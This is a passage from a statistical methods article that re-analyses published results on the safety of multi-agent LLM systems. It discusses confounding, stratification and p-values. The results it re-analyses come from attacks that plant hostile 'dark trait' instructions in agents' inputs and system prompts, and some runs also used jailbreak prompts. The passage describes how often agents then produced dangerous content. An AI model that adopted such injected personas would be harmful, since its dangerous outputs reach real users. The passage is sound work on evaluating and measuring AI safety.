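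Actions can also depend on earlier actions in the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4's code edits in the SWE-agent framework eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If dangerous outputs follow a similar pattern, one makes another more likely.

Zhang and colleagues observed the opposite. When AutoGen received the human-input attack on dangerous tasks, its joint danger rate fell from 25.5% in the first round to 4.2% in the third. They think dangerous content built up in the agents' memory until it triggered the model's safety training. The early rounds would then account for most of the increase in the process danger rate that comes from running more rounds.

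*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly, because it used the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If each turn had carried the same independent risk and every episode had run to the limit, it would have risen to about 76%. Episodes could end early, which may explain part of the shortfall. The effect varied by type of risk. The unsafe rate for failures involving many accumulated errors rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, but the rate for agents drifting from their objective stayed at 62.9%.

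More agents can also make the final result safer while making it more likely that something dangerous appears along the way. If three independent agents each have a 10% chance of giving a dangerous answer and the system goes with the majority, the final answer will be dangerous 2.8% of the time, but at least one agent will give a dangerous answer 27% of the time (the process danger rate).

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied a main agent that consults subagents. In tasks where at least one subagent gave an unsafe response, consulting all four reduced the main agent's adoption of unsafe responses from 63.8% to 33.5%. Further downstream, the share of tasks in which the risk propagated fell by only five percentage points. A study would miss the benefit entirely if it labeled each run by its worst output, but labeling only the final output would leave out unsafe responses earlier in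 the run.

### Which agents read the attack

The same attack reaches different agents in different frameworks. In AutoGen, all the agents read the user's instructions, so under the human-input attack they all read the hostile text. In Camel, neither the agent playing the user nor the one playing the assistant reads that text directly. Zhang and colleagues say this is why Camel was the safest framework on safe tasks. But in their results, MetaGPT was safer than Camel under this attack. The process danger rate was 2.6% for MetaGPT and 94.9% for Camel. The joint danger rate was zero for MetaGPT and between 1.0% and 2.6% for Camel, depending on the round.

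The trait scores show the same difference in exposure. For each framework, *PsySafe* gives the mean of the agents' average scores and the standard deviation between them. Under the human-input attack on safe tasks, AutoGPT had a mean of 58.5 and a standard deviation of 24.8. With two agents, their average scores must have been 35 to 50 points apart, depending on which standard deviation formula the paper used. The mean is close to the middle of the scale, but probably neither agent's score was. The AutoGen agents, with a standard deviation of 5.1, were only 7 to 10 points apart.

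Averaging over agents can therefore hide a dangerous one. Suppose the attack reaches a single agent, which scores 80 and always gives a dangerous output, while the other agents score 30 and are harmless. The average score is 55 in a team of two and about 38 in a team of six. The larger team looks safer by this measure, even though both teams have a process danger rate of 100%.

### Task mix

Tasks can create an association in two ways. If some frameworks get more dangerous tasks than others, the frameworks will have different danger rates even if they respond identically to any given task. If every framework gets the same tasks, the kind of task can still affect both the trait score and the danger, creating an association even within one framework.

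Different task mixes can make equally safe frameworks look different. Without an attack, AutoGen's process danger rate was 2.0% on safe tasks and 31.2% on dangerous ones. Suppose two frameworks have these rates, but safe tasks make up 80% of the first framework's runs and 20% of the second's. Their overall danger rates will be 7.8% and 25.4%. If the second framework's agents also have higher trait scores, perhaps because of their role descriptions, the pooled data will show a positive correlation between trait scores and danger rates.

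*PsySafe* largely avoids this problem in its main comparison if each framework attempted the same 200 safe and 659 dangerous tasks. But its comparisons of base models, attacks and defences used a smaller set of 60 safe and 65 dangerous tasks. If AutoGen's danger rate for each kind of task stayed the same, the change in mix alone would lower its overall danger rate from 24% to 17%. It is therefore better to compare the two sets of results separately for each kind of task, as the paper's tables allow.

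Even when every framework gets the same tasks, the mix of tasks can create an association within a framework. In AutoGen without an attack, this effect is small. Dangerous tasks raised the process danger rate by 29 points, but the average trait score fell only from 33.0 to 31.1. Because the score fell while the danger rose, the task mix would slightly reduce the correlation between them.

Under the human-input attack, both measures moved in the same direction. AutoGen's average trait score was 51.1 on safe tasks and 32.1 on dangerous ones, and its process danger rate was 99.5% on safe tasks and 76.9% on dangerous ones. The covariance due to the kind of task is the product of the two shares of tasks and the two differences:

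0.233 × 0.767 × 19.0 × 0.226 = 0.77

If trait scores varied only with the kind of task, the correlation would be 0.25. Other variation in the scores would reduce the correlation, but it would still be positive even if agents with higher scores were no more dangerous on any given kind of task. The association arises within one framework and one attack condition, so neither could be the confounder.

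The effects of the framework and the task can also be impossible to separate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified task failures, rather than dangerous outputs, in seven multi-agent frameworks. In its sets of 30 runs per framework, three frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, shared a programming benchmark, while each of the other four had its own. AG2 worked on school mathematics problems, for example, and HyperAgent fixed bugs in real software. Two of those four also ran on a different base model from the rest.

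If HyperAgent fails more often than AG2 in such data, the reason might be the framework or the difficulty of fixing bugs. No statistical adjustment can separate these explanations, because the data include no runs of AG2 on the bugs or of HyperAgent on the mathematics. Cemri and colleagues warn against using these runs to compare the frameworks. They do compare ChatDev with MetaGPT, which is reasonable because both ran on the same benchmark.

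The same problem can arise with base models. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, notes that earlier studies of coding agents used different language models for different frameworks. One compared OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running on DeepSeek-V3, so the differences in behaviour could have come from either the framework or the model.

### Unequal weights

A framework with more observations has more influence on the pooled correlation, although a larger sample doesn't create an association by itself. In the first two-framework example from the previous section, the pooled correlation was 0.35 with equal numbers of runs. It would be 0.22 if nine-tenths of the runs came from A, the safer framework, and 0.15 if nine-tenths came from B.

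Some frameworks can count more than others in an analysis even if researchers run them all equally often. In *PsySafe*, each of the four frameworks supplies a quarter of the data if each run counts as one observation. If each action counts instead, one attempt at a task by all four frameworks produces 6 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 17 observations, of which Camel and AutoGen supply 12, or 71% (72% if Camel's task-restating agent is included). Counting actions would increase the full study's observations from 10,308 to as many as 43,809 without adding any runs.

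If sample size were counted in actions, AutoGPT would get only 12% of the weight and Camel 35%. In the paper's four plots, the distributions of scores for safe and dangerous outputs were clearly separate in AutoGPT but overlapped in Camel. AutoGPT, which had the clearest separation, would therefore have the least influence on the within-framework part of the pooled covariance. This could cause the pooled figure to underestimate the typical association within frameworks, while differences between the frameworks could cause it to overestimate that association.

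Counting actions can also distort the results for a single framework if dangerous runs are longer or shorter than safe ones. Rombaut cites a study of three coding agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. If a fifth of runs fail and those runs are 50% longer, they account for 27% of the actions. Dangerous runs might also be longer, or they might be shorter if agents stop after refusing. *PsySafe* used a fixed number of rounds for each framework, which should have limited this problem.

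### The base rate of danger

The point-biserial correlation also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of observations that are dangerous. Let q be this share, and let d be the gap between the mean trait scores of dangerous and safe outputs, measured in standard deviations *within* each group. If that standard deviation is the same in both groups, the variance of all the scores is the variance within the groups plus q(1 − q) times the squared gap between the means. Substituting this into the formula for the correlation gives

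r = d√[q(1 − q)] / √[1 + d²q(1 − q)]

If the mean trait scores of dangerous and safe outputs differ by one standard deviation, r is 0.45 when half of the outputs are dangerous, 0.29 when 10% are, and 0.14 when 2% are. The trait score distinguishes dangerous outputs from safe ones equally well in all three cases. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen dangerous output has a 76% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

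The correlation also shrinks if nearly all outputs are dangerous, because q(1 − q) is the same for 98% as for 2%. Attacks that raise the share of dangerous outputs from a low rate to about 50% can therefore increase the correlation, and stronger attacks can reduce it again, even if the gap in scores stays the same.

Ranking frameworks by their correlations is therefore risky. In runs on dangerous tasks without an attack, AutoGPT's process danger rate was 3.6% and AutoGen's was 31.2%. The same one-standard-deviation gap would produce a correlation of 0.18 in AutoGPT and 0.42 in AutoGen. A reader might conclude that the trait matters more in AutoGen, when only the danger rate differs.

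The base rate also depends on whether researchers count actions or runs. If a run consists of six independent actions, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, 47% of runs will contain at least one dangerous action. A gap of one standard deviation between dangerous and safe actions then gives a correlation of 0.29, while the same gap between dangerous and safe runs gives 0.45. Reporting the gap and the base rate alongside the correlation would avoid much of this confusion.

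### Measurement that differs by framework

A framework can also change what a test measures. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from a simulated data service. The service sometimes returns errors, duplicates and summary rows, which the agent has to deal with before submitting its records. Two language models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

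The benchmark had two faults. The framework retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's report on its own work but did not compare the records with the correct ones, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then tested seven models with the original framework and with one that left the decisions to the model. They graded each submission twice, once with the old scoring program and once by comparing it with the correct records. With the original framework, all seven models submitted identical data, so even the comparison with the correct records couldn't distinguish them. When the models made the decisions, that comparison produced scores from 0 to 1, while the old program still gave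 partial credit to a model whose submissions were entirely wrong. The experiment covered one task with five repetitions, but the effect was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Scores on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, also depended on the framework, even though the benchmark's scoring program correctly rejected wrong answers. Changing only the framework moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed how the models ranked. However, each combination of model and framework was tested on only 15 tasks, so these differences could be partly noise.

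Safety studies can have similar problems if the judge sees different material from different frameworks. In *PsySafe*, the judge read the explanatory documents of MetaGPT's product manager, architect and project manager, but not the work of its engineer or quality tester. If the documents make a harmful program sound harmless and the engineer then writes the program, the judge will record a safe run. MetaGPT's relatively low danger rates may partly reflect which of its outputs the judge read.

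The attack text could also affect the judge. On safe tasks, it includes an instruction for agents to begin every reply with a set phrase stating that their solution embodies dark traits. A judge might label a reply dangerous because of this phrase, even if the rest is harmless. Frameworks with strict document formats might drop the phrase, which would make their agents look safer. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen without the instructions that include this phrase. On safe tasks, the process danger rate fell from 100% to 85%, and the first-round joint danger rate fell from 50% to 1.6%. But those instructions also make agents follow the dark character more closely, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the judge. Removing the phrase from the outputs before judging them would be a better test.

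Technical failures can have the same effect. In *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for testing multi-agent frameworks, 53% of AgentVerse's errors on one question-answering benchmark were format errors, which left it with no final answer. A safety judge would find nothing dangerous in a missing answer. If half of a framework's completed runs are dangerous but a fifth of all its runs fail this way, counting the failures as safe lowers its danger rate from 50% to 40%.

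## What stratifying by framework removes and what it leaves

Stratifying by framework means comparing each run only with other runs of the same framework, so anything constant within a framework, such as the number of agents or their role descriptions, can't create a correlation between trait scores and danger. The methods for doing this make different assumptions and answer slightly different questions, but none of them removes confounding by factors that vary within a framework, such as whether the experimenters attacked the system in a given run.

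### Separate estimates

The simplest method is to calculate the correlation, or the difference in danger rates, separately for each framework. This works even if the frameworks differ greatly, but it assumes that nothing else within a framework affects both the score and the danger. Each estimate is also noisier because it uses fewer runs.

Anyone who wants a single figure must then average the estimates. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this for 11 language models, comparing what the models reported about themselves with how they behaved. They calculated a correlation for each combination of a model, a task and a questionnaire scale, usually from about 54 observations. They then converted each correlation r to

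z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which makes its sampling error nearly independent of its size, averaged the z values with more weight on the more precise ones, and converted the result back. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the averages for individual models ranged from −0.53 to 0.75. An overall average would hide most of that variation.

The four plots in *PsySafe* are only a step towards separate estimates. Probability curves like these normally have the same area however many outputs they represent, so a reader can see which group tends to score higher but can't work out the danger rate or the correlation. The plots also don't include a rule for combining them, so they provide no adjusted estimate to compare with the pooled 0.41.

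### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Mantel and Haenszel (1959) proposed a formula that combines several two-by-two tables into one odds ratio. For each framework, let a and b be the numbers of dangerous and safe runs with high scores, c and d the numbers of dangerous and safe runs with low scores, and n the total. The combined odds ratio is

OR = Σ(ad / n) / Σ(bc / n)

where both sums are over the frameworks. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

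In the first two-framework example, framework A had 10 dangerous and 90 safe runs with high scores, and 90 dangerous and 810 safe runs with low scores. Framework B had 450 of each with high scores and 50 of each with low scores. The calculation is:

| | ad / n | bc / n |
|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 10 × 810 / 1,000 = 8.1 | 90 × 90 / 1,000 = 8.1 |
| Framework B | 450 × 50 / 1,000 = 22.5 | 450 × 50 / 1,000 = 22.5 |
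| Sum | 30.6 | 30.6 |

The combined odds ratio is 30.6 / 30.6 = 1, while the pooled odds ratio is 5.2. In the example with a full reversal, the pooled odds ratio is 4.2 and the combined odds ratio is 0.66, which correctly shows that high-scoring agents are safer within each framework.

The formula averages odds ratios rather than percentages because averaging percentages can understate an association when danger rates are close to 0% or 100%. Mantel and Haenszel imagine comparing 1% with 5% in one group and 95% with 99% in another. The odds ratio is about 5 in both groups. Averaging the percentages first gives 48% and 52%, which have an odds ratio of only 1.2.

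A single odds ratio is most useful if the true ratio is the same in every framework. Mantel and Haenszel called this assumption "usually untenable" and offered their formula as a compromise between weighting groups by precision and by importance. Breslow and Day, in a textbook on cancer research, recommend testing whether the odds ratios differ between groups. If they do, describing and explaining the differences matters more than giving a summary figure.

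Breslow and Day's example shows that stratifying may change very little. People in the French department of Ille-et-Vilaine who drank at least 80 grams of alcohol a day had about 5.6 times the odds of oesophageal cancer. Age was a plausible confounder because the patients were on average about ten years older than the comparison group. But age and drinking were only weakly related, and stratifying by age reduced the test statistic only slightly.

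The method also needs two-valued variables and a limited number of separate groups, as Fidler and Nagelkerke (2013) point out in *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited*. To apply it to *PsySafe*, an analyst would have to divide the trait scores into high and low. A cut at 60, the middle of the scale, would put every framework's average score in the low group without an attack and in the high group under the strongest attack. Stratifying by framework alone would then mostly compare attacked runs with unattacked ones.

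Adding the attack and the kind of task to the strata would help, but some strata would add nothing to either sum. This happens when every run in a stratum is dangerous, because b and d are then zero, and also when every run is safe. *PsySafe* has three such cases: AutoGen's process danger rate was 100% on safe tasks under the strongest attack, and MetaGPT's and AutoGPT's were zero on safe tasks without an attack. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* warns that losing many participants this way can reduce statistical power and introduce bias.

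### Subtracting each framework's mean

It is possible to keep the full range of scores by subtracting each framework's average from both variables. For run i of framework j,

Dᵢⱼ − D̄ⱼ = β(Tᵢⱼ − T̄ⱼ) + eᵢⱼ

where T is the trait score, D is 1 for a dangerous run and 0 for a safe one, a bar marks the framework's average, and e is the part that the score doesn't explain. The slope β is the change in the probability of danger for each extra point on the score. Economists call this a fixed-effects model. Giving every framework its own intercept in an ordinary regression produces the same slope.

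In the first two-framework example, with scores coded as 0 and 1, a high-score run in framework A is 0.9 above the framework's mean score and a low-score run is 0.1 below it. High-score and low-score runs both have a danger rate of 10% in framework A, and both have a rate of 50% in framework B, so β is zero.

The model assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same slope in every framework. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) describes how this assumption can mislead. An influential study had concluded that democracy leads countries to lower their tariffs. Allowing the slope to differ between countries shrank the estimated effect from −0.227 to −0.143 and made its margin of error much larger. The relationship depended on a single country, Bangladesh.

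Fixed effects also discard all information about differences between frameworks. *GMM-lev estimation and individual heterogeneity* (2023) notes that such a model can't estimate the effects of variables that belong to the higher-level units. For agents, this would include the effect of adding a reviewer to a framework, if every run of that framework has one.

### Mundlak's within and between terms

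In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak proposed a model that keeps both kinds of difference. His idea, as *Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses* (2026) explains, was to let the unexplained part of each group's outcome depend on the group's average for the explanatory variable. One way to write the model is

Dᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_W(Tᵢⱼ − T̄ⱼ) + β_B T̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

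The within slope β_W compares runs of the same framework, and the between slope β_B compares the frameworks' averages. The term uⱼ is everything else that makes framework j more or less dangerous than its average score predicts. Mundlak's original version uses the raw score Tᵢⱼ instead of its difference from the framework's average, so the coefficient on that average becomes β_B − β_W. Both versions fit the data equally well.

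The two slopes can have opposite signs, like the correlations for individuals and for states in Robinson's census data.

When the effects are linear, the within slope is the same as the fixed-effects slope, a result that *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023) credits to Mundlak. An ordinary regression on the pooled runs gives a mixture of the two slopes:

pooled slope = (1 − b(T)) × β_W + b(T) × β_B

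b(T) is again the share of the variance in trait scores that lies between frameworks. In the first two-framework example, β_W is 0, β_B is 0.5 and b(T) is 0.64, so the pooled slope is 0.32. This is the difference between the pooled danger rates of 46% and 14%.

Mundlak's model usually treats the framework terms uⱼ as draws from a normal distribution, an assumption that is hard to check with only four frameworks. Anything that differs between frameworks can also confound the between slope. Such differences don't confound the within slope, but Bell and colleagues stress that unmeasured variables that change *within* a group can still bias it.

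### Re-analysing the PsySafe averages

The *PsySafe* paper reports averages rather than the results of individual runs. Its main table gives an average trait score and a process danger rate for each combination of 4 frameworks, 3 attack conditions and 2 kinds of task, which makes 24 cells. Each cell in the table below shows the trait score, then the process danger rate. The "combined" attack puts hostile text in both the human input and the agents' system prompts.

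| | No attack, safe tasks | No attack, dangerous tasks | Human input, safe tasks | Human input, dangerous tasks | Combined, safe tasks | Combined, dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 30.0 / 5.6% | 29.6 / 16.0% | 41.1 / 94.9% | 33.3 / 85.2% | 76.6 / 98.0% | 68.0 / 96.8% |
| AutoGen | 33.0 / 2.0% | 31.1 / 31.2% | 51.1 / 99.5% | 32.1 / 76.9% | 81.9 / 100% | 79.2 / 97.7% |
| MetaGPT | 33.6 / 0% | 36.6 / 14.7% | 60.1 / 2.6% | 61.0 / 51.7% | 79.9 / 57.0% | 79.3 / 80.8% |
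| AutoGPT | 29.3 / 0% | 26.4 / 3.6% | 58.5 / 94.4% | 57.4 / 97.0% | 88.1 / 94.9% | 87.8 / 95.3% |

The correlations below are new arithmetic on these averages, not results that Zhang and colleagues reported. Every cell has the same weight.

| Comparison | Correlation of trait score and process danger rate |
|---|---|
| All 24 cells pooled | 0.66 |
| The four frameworks' averages | −0.61 |
| Within frameworks | 0.78 |
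| Attack and kind of task held constant | −0.25 |
| Framework, attack and kind of task held constant | 0.07 |

We hold the attack and the kind of task constant by subtracting the average of each column in the table above from the cells in that column. We then hold the framework constant as well by subtracting each framework's average from what is left. Adjusting for the attack and the kind of task separately, rather than for each combination, changes the last two figures only to −0.23 and 0.09.

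Stratifying by framework makes the correlation stronger. It is 0.69 within Camel, 0.72 within AutoGen, 0.82 within MetaGPT and 0.86 within AutoGPT. The differences between frameworks must therefore have been masking part of the association rather than creating it. MetaGPT has the highest average trait score, 58.4, but by far the lowest average process danger rate, 34.5%, compared with 64% to 68% in the other three frameworks.

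Mundlak's model shows the same pattern in its slopes. Each extra point of trait score is associated with a process danger rate 1.42 percentage points higher within a framework, but 1.70 points lower between frameworks. Only 5.3% of the variance in scores lies between frameworks, so the pooled slope is 0.947 × 1.416 − 0.053 × 1.696 = 1.25, close to the within slope. The between slope depends almost entirely on MetaGPT and shrinks to −0.18 without it.

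These averages suggest that the frameworks did not inflate the 0.41 correlation in *PsySafe*, but the within-framework correlation of 0.78 does not confirm that the trait matters.

### The attack as a common cause

Every framework went through all three attack conditions, so comparing a framework only with itself leaves the differences between attacks in place. They are very large:

| Attack condition | Average trait score | Average process danger rate |
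|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.2 | 9.1% |
| Human input | 49.3 | 75.3% |
| Combined | 80.1 | 90.1% |

The backdoor path through the attack therefore stays open:

trait score ← attack → dangerous output

Because every framework has the same number of cells under each attack, we can divide the pooled covariance of 582 (score points times percentage points) into separate contributions. Differences between frameworks contribute −42, differences between attacks contribute +623, and everything else, including the kind of task, adds up to less than 1. Almost all of the within-framework association in these averages therefore comes from comparing attacked with unattacked agents.

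The attack text gave the agents their dark traits, so holding the attack constant removes the variation that the researchers created. This would be a good objection to the adjustment if the attack could affect danger only by changing the trait. Comparing attack conditions would then be a fair test of the trait, and adjusting for the attack would discard most of the information.

The averages suggest that the attack affects the two measurements separately. When Camel received the human-input attack on dangerous tasks, its process danger rate rose from 16.0% to 85.2%, but its trait score rose by only 3.6 points. When MetaGPT received the same attack on safe tasks, its trait score rose by 26.5 points, but its process danger rate reached only 2.6%. If the attack affected the danger rate only by changing the trait, the trait would have to be very badly measured to produce this pattern, which is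 possible given the doubts about the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is that hostile text can change the questionnaire answers, the task outputs or both, depending on which agents read it and what they have to write.

More generally, an analyst can adjust only for common causes that someone has thought of and recorded. According to a text published by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, even several studies can at most rule out biased design and *known* risk factors as explanations for an association.

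### A different danger rate, a different answer

The near-zero correlation of 0.07 might suggest that the trait score has nothing to do with danger once the framework, the attack and the kind of task are constant. It would be rash to conclude this. Repeating the calculation with the joint danger rate for the first round gives quite different results:

| Comparison | Process danger rate | First-round joint danger rate |
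|---|---|---|
| All 24 cells pooled | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The four frameworks' averages | −0.61 | 0.37 |
| Within frameworks | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Attack and kind of task held constant | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| Framework, attack and kind of task held constant | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The pooled correlation is almost the same for both danger rates, but the fully adjusted correlation for the joint rate is 0.54, which supports an association. The joint rate may be the better measure because a high average score suggests that several agents took on the dark character, which should affect whether *all* of them give dangerous outputs more than whether at least one does.

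However, most of the association comes from AutoGPT, one of a small number of frameworks. AutoGPT has the highest scores under the combined attack, and its joint danger rates are 60% to 74% under both attacks. Excluding it lowers the adjusted correlation from 0.54 to 0.16 for the joint rate and from 0.07 to −0.24 for the process rate.

Subtracting averages may not be enough, because it removes only the attack's average effect across the four frameworks. If the hostile text reaches AutoGPT's agents more directly than MetaGPT's, it will raise both the scores and the danger more in AutoGPT. That difference remains after the adjustment and can still create a correlation between scores and danger.

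A finer comparison from the table holds both framework and attack constant by pairing each framework's results on dangerous tasks with its results on safe tasks under the same attack. This gives 12 pairs. After subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of task, the correlation between the change in trait score and the change in danger is 0.70 for the process rate and 0.29 for the joint rate. The process rate has the stronger association here, the opposite of the previous result.

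Even the 0.70 isn't free of confounding, because the two halves of each pair differ in the kind of task. In AutoGen under the human-input attack, for example, both the trait score and the process danger rate were lower on dangerous tasks. If openly dangerous requests trigger the model's safety training, both could fall even though the trait doesn't affect behaviour. Separating the two explanations would require comparing runs of the same kind of task, but the table contains only their average.

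### Changing the base model

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten base models, which lets us examine the association while holding the framework and the attack constant. They used AutoGen for their smaller experiments, and their GPT-3.5 Turbo results in this comparison are identical to those they report elsewhere for the combined attack on AutoGen, so we can reasonably infer that every model ran in AutoGen under that attack. Claude 2 also received a jailbreak prompt (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) and has no trait score for dangerous tasks, which leaves nine comparable models.

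| Base model | Safe tasks: trait score / process danger rate | Dangerous tasks: trait score / process danger rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 / 83.3% | 99.6 / 30.8% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 98.6 / 100% | 97.0 / 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.0 / 100% | 83.3 / 98.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.4 / 95.0% | 96.6 / 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.0 / 35.0% | 67.3 / 67.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 103.3 / 63.3% | 101.0 / 90.8% |
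| Llama 2 70B | 100.0 / 93.3% | 99.7 / 64.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 107.4 / 98.3% | 107.1 / 86.1% |
| InternLM 20B | 100.6 / 78.3% | 101.8 / 58.4% |

On dangerous tasks, the correlation between the trait score and the process danger rate is −0.09. On safe tasks it is 0.59, but this apparent support for the trait depends on Llama 2 7B, the model with both the lowest score and the lowest danger rate. Among the other eight models, the correlation is −0.36 on safe tasks and −0.34 on dangerous tasks.

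The negative figures are also weak evidence. Seven of the nine models score above 96 on both kinds of task, so the comparison mostly concerns small differences among agents that all accepted the dark character. Three of the models are versions of Llama 2 and three come from OpenAI, so there are effectively fewer than nine independent comparisons.

To explain the Llama 2 results, Zhang and colleagues say that larger models follow the dark character more closely, get worse trait scores and so become more dangerous. This fits the step from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not the step from 13 billion to 70 billion. There, the process danger rate on safe tasks rose by 30 percentage points while the trait score fell by about 3, and on dangerous tasks both fell. The larger model may have been better at turning a hostile instruction into a harmful answer, which is a difference in ability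 and not necessarily in character.

### From averages to runs

All of these correlations use averages, so they can't show whether higher-scoring runs *within* a cell are more dangerous. Suppose two cells each have an average trait score of 50 and a danger rate of 50%. In both, half the runs score 30 and are safe, while the other half score 70 and are dangerous. The cell averages show no association, although the score perfectly predicts which runs are dangerous. The re-analysis therefore doesn't refute an association among individual runs.

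Differences between cells alone could produce the published correlation of 0.41, even if trait scores had no relationship with danger inside any cell. This assumes that each run is one observation, that every framework attempted all 859 tasks under each attack, and that a run counts as dangerous if at least one output is. If scores didn't vary within cells, the correlation would be 0.53. Variation unrelated to danger would lower it, and a standard deviation of about 17 points in each cell, which is quite possible on a scale from 12 to 108, would bring it down to 0.41.

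The differences between cells, most of which come from the attack, could produce a pooled correlation of about 0.41. The correlation therefore gives little reason to believe in an additional association among runs with the same framework, attack and kind of task. This doesn't show that the score was useless within the cells, since the paper's observations may not have been runs.

Danger rates near 100% also make any such association harder to detect. Ten of the 16 cells with an attack have process danger rates above 94%, so a darker trait could hardly raise them. The problem is clearest in a separate experiment, where Zhang and colleagues tried five versions of the attack on AutoGen. On safe tasks, the average trait score ranged from 54.0 to 88.1, while the process danger rate was 100% for all five. The first-round joint danger rate did vary, but not in step with the score. It was 68.3% for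 an attack that produced an average score of 71.2 and 16.6% for one that produced a score of 82.3.

Four frameworks are also very few for estimating anything about frameworks in general, and more runs of the same four would not solve this. The run-level records would be enough to test whether the score predicts danger within these frameworks. An analyst could take each run's score and danger label, subtract the averages for its framework, attack condition and task, and then correlate what remains. This would not prove that the trait causes danger, but it would remove the attack and the task's difficulty as explanations.

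## What a p-value from pooled runs can show

A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if certain assumptions were true. When researchers pool runs from several frameworks, some of those assumptions are usually false, so they can easily get a very small p-value that is hard to interpret.

### The assumptions inside a p-value

The American Statistical Association (ASA) had never taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice until 2016, when it published a statement on p-values. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, give an informal definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. For a correlation r from n observations, the usual summary is

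t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

If there is no correlation, t should be near zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one when there is no correlation.

The statistical model contains more than the hypothesis of no correlation. For a study of agents, it also includes these assumptions:

- The observations are independent of one another.
- Any runs that dropped out did so at random.
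- The researchers did not choose the analysis because of its result.
- If the hypothesis is that the trait has no *effect*, nothing else affects both the trait score and the danger.

In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a p-value tests all of the statistical model's assumptions together. A very small p-value suggests that something in the model is wrong, but doesn't identify which part. It also isn't the probability that there is no association, or that chance alone produced the result, because the calculation assumes both.

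In the first two-framework example, the 2,000 runs have a pooled correlation of 0.35 between trait score and danger, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Within each framework, high-score and low-score runs are equally dangerous, so the p-value there is 1. The small p-value correctly shows that chance is a very poor explanation for the pooled association. But rejecting a correlation of zero doesn't identify the cause, which here is the framework.

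The exact size of a p-value this small has no practical meaning. In this example, two standard tests give about 10⁻⁵⁴ and 10⁻⁵⁸. Greenland and colleagues generally want researchers to report exact p-values but accept an inequality such as "p < 0.001" when the value is very small, because the assumptions are never certain enough to justify more precision.

The p-value of "0.0" that Zhang and colleagues printed beside their correlation of 0.41 is unclear. If they rounded to one decimal place, the p-value could be anything below 0.05. Alternatively, their software may have returned zero because the p-value was smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can store. A correlation of 0.41 produces a p-value that small once the software treats about 8,000 observations as independent. The full design had 10,308 runs, so this is quite possible.

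### Counting independent observations

The same correlation of 0.41 can be unremarkable or overwhelming, depending on the number of independent observations.

| Independent observations | t | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.91 to 0.98 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 14.2 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| 10,308 | 45.6 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.39 to 0.43 |

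(A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies, if all the assumptions hold.)

*PsySafe* has four frameworks, 24 combinations of framework, attack and kind of task, and perhaps 10,308 runs, so each of these rows except the third matches one way of counting its data. Software will calculate a p-value for any of them, but it can't check whether the observations in a data file are independent.

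As an extreme case, suppose researchers compare two frameworks on ten tasks. Only framework A gives a dangerous output on seven of them, and only framework B does on the other three. The p-value is 0.34, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers then run every task ten times with the model's randomness turned off, and every repeat gives the same result. If they count the repeats as new observations, the score becomes 70 to 30 and the p-value falls to 0.00008, though they have learned nothing new. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks and points out that enough repeats can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

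Real repeats usually vary, so they add some information. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a model's separate answers to one prompt may be independent draws from its possible outputs. They aren't independent in the way different people's answers are, because they share parameters and training. Many repeats can therefore establish how one model responds to one prompt, but they are poor evidence about other prompts or models.

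### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of observations that resemble one another a cluster. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the resemblance. It is the share of the variance that lies between clusters, so it is 0 if runs in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. With m observations in each cluster, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

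design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

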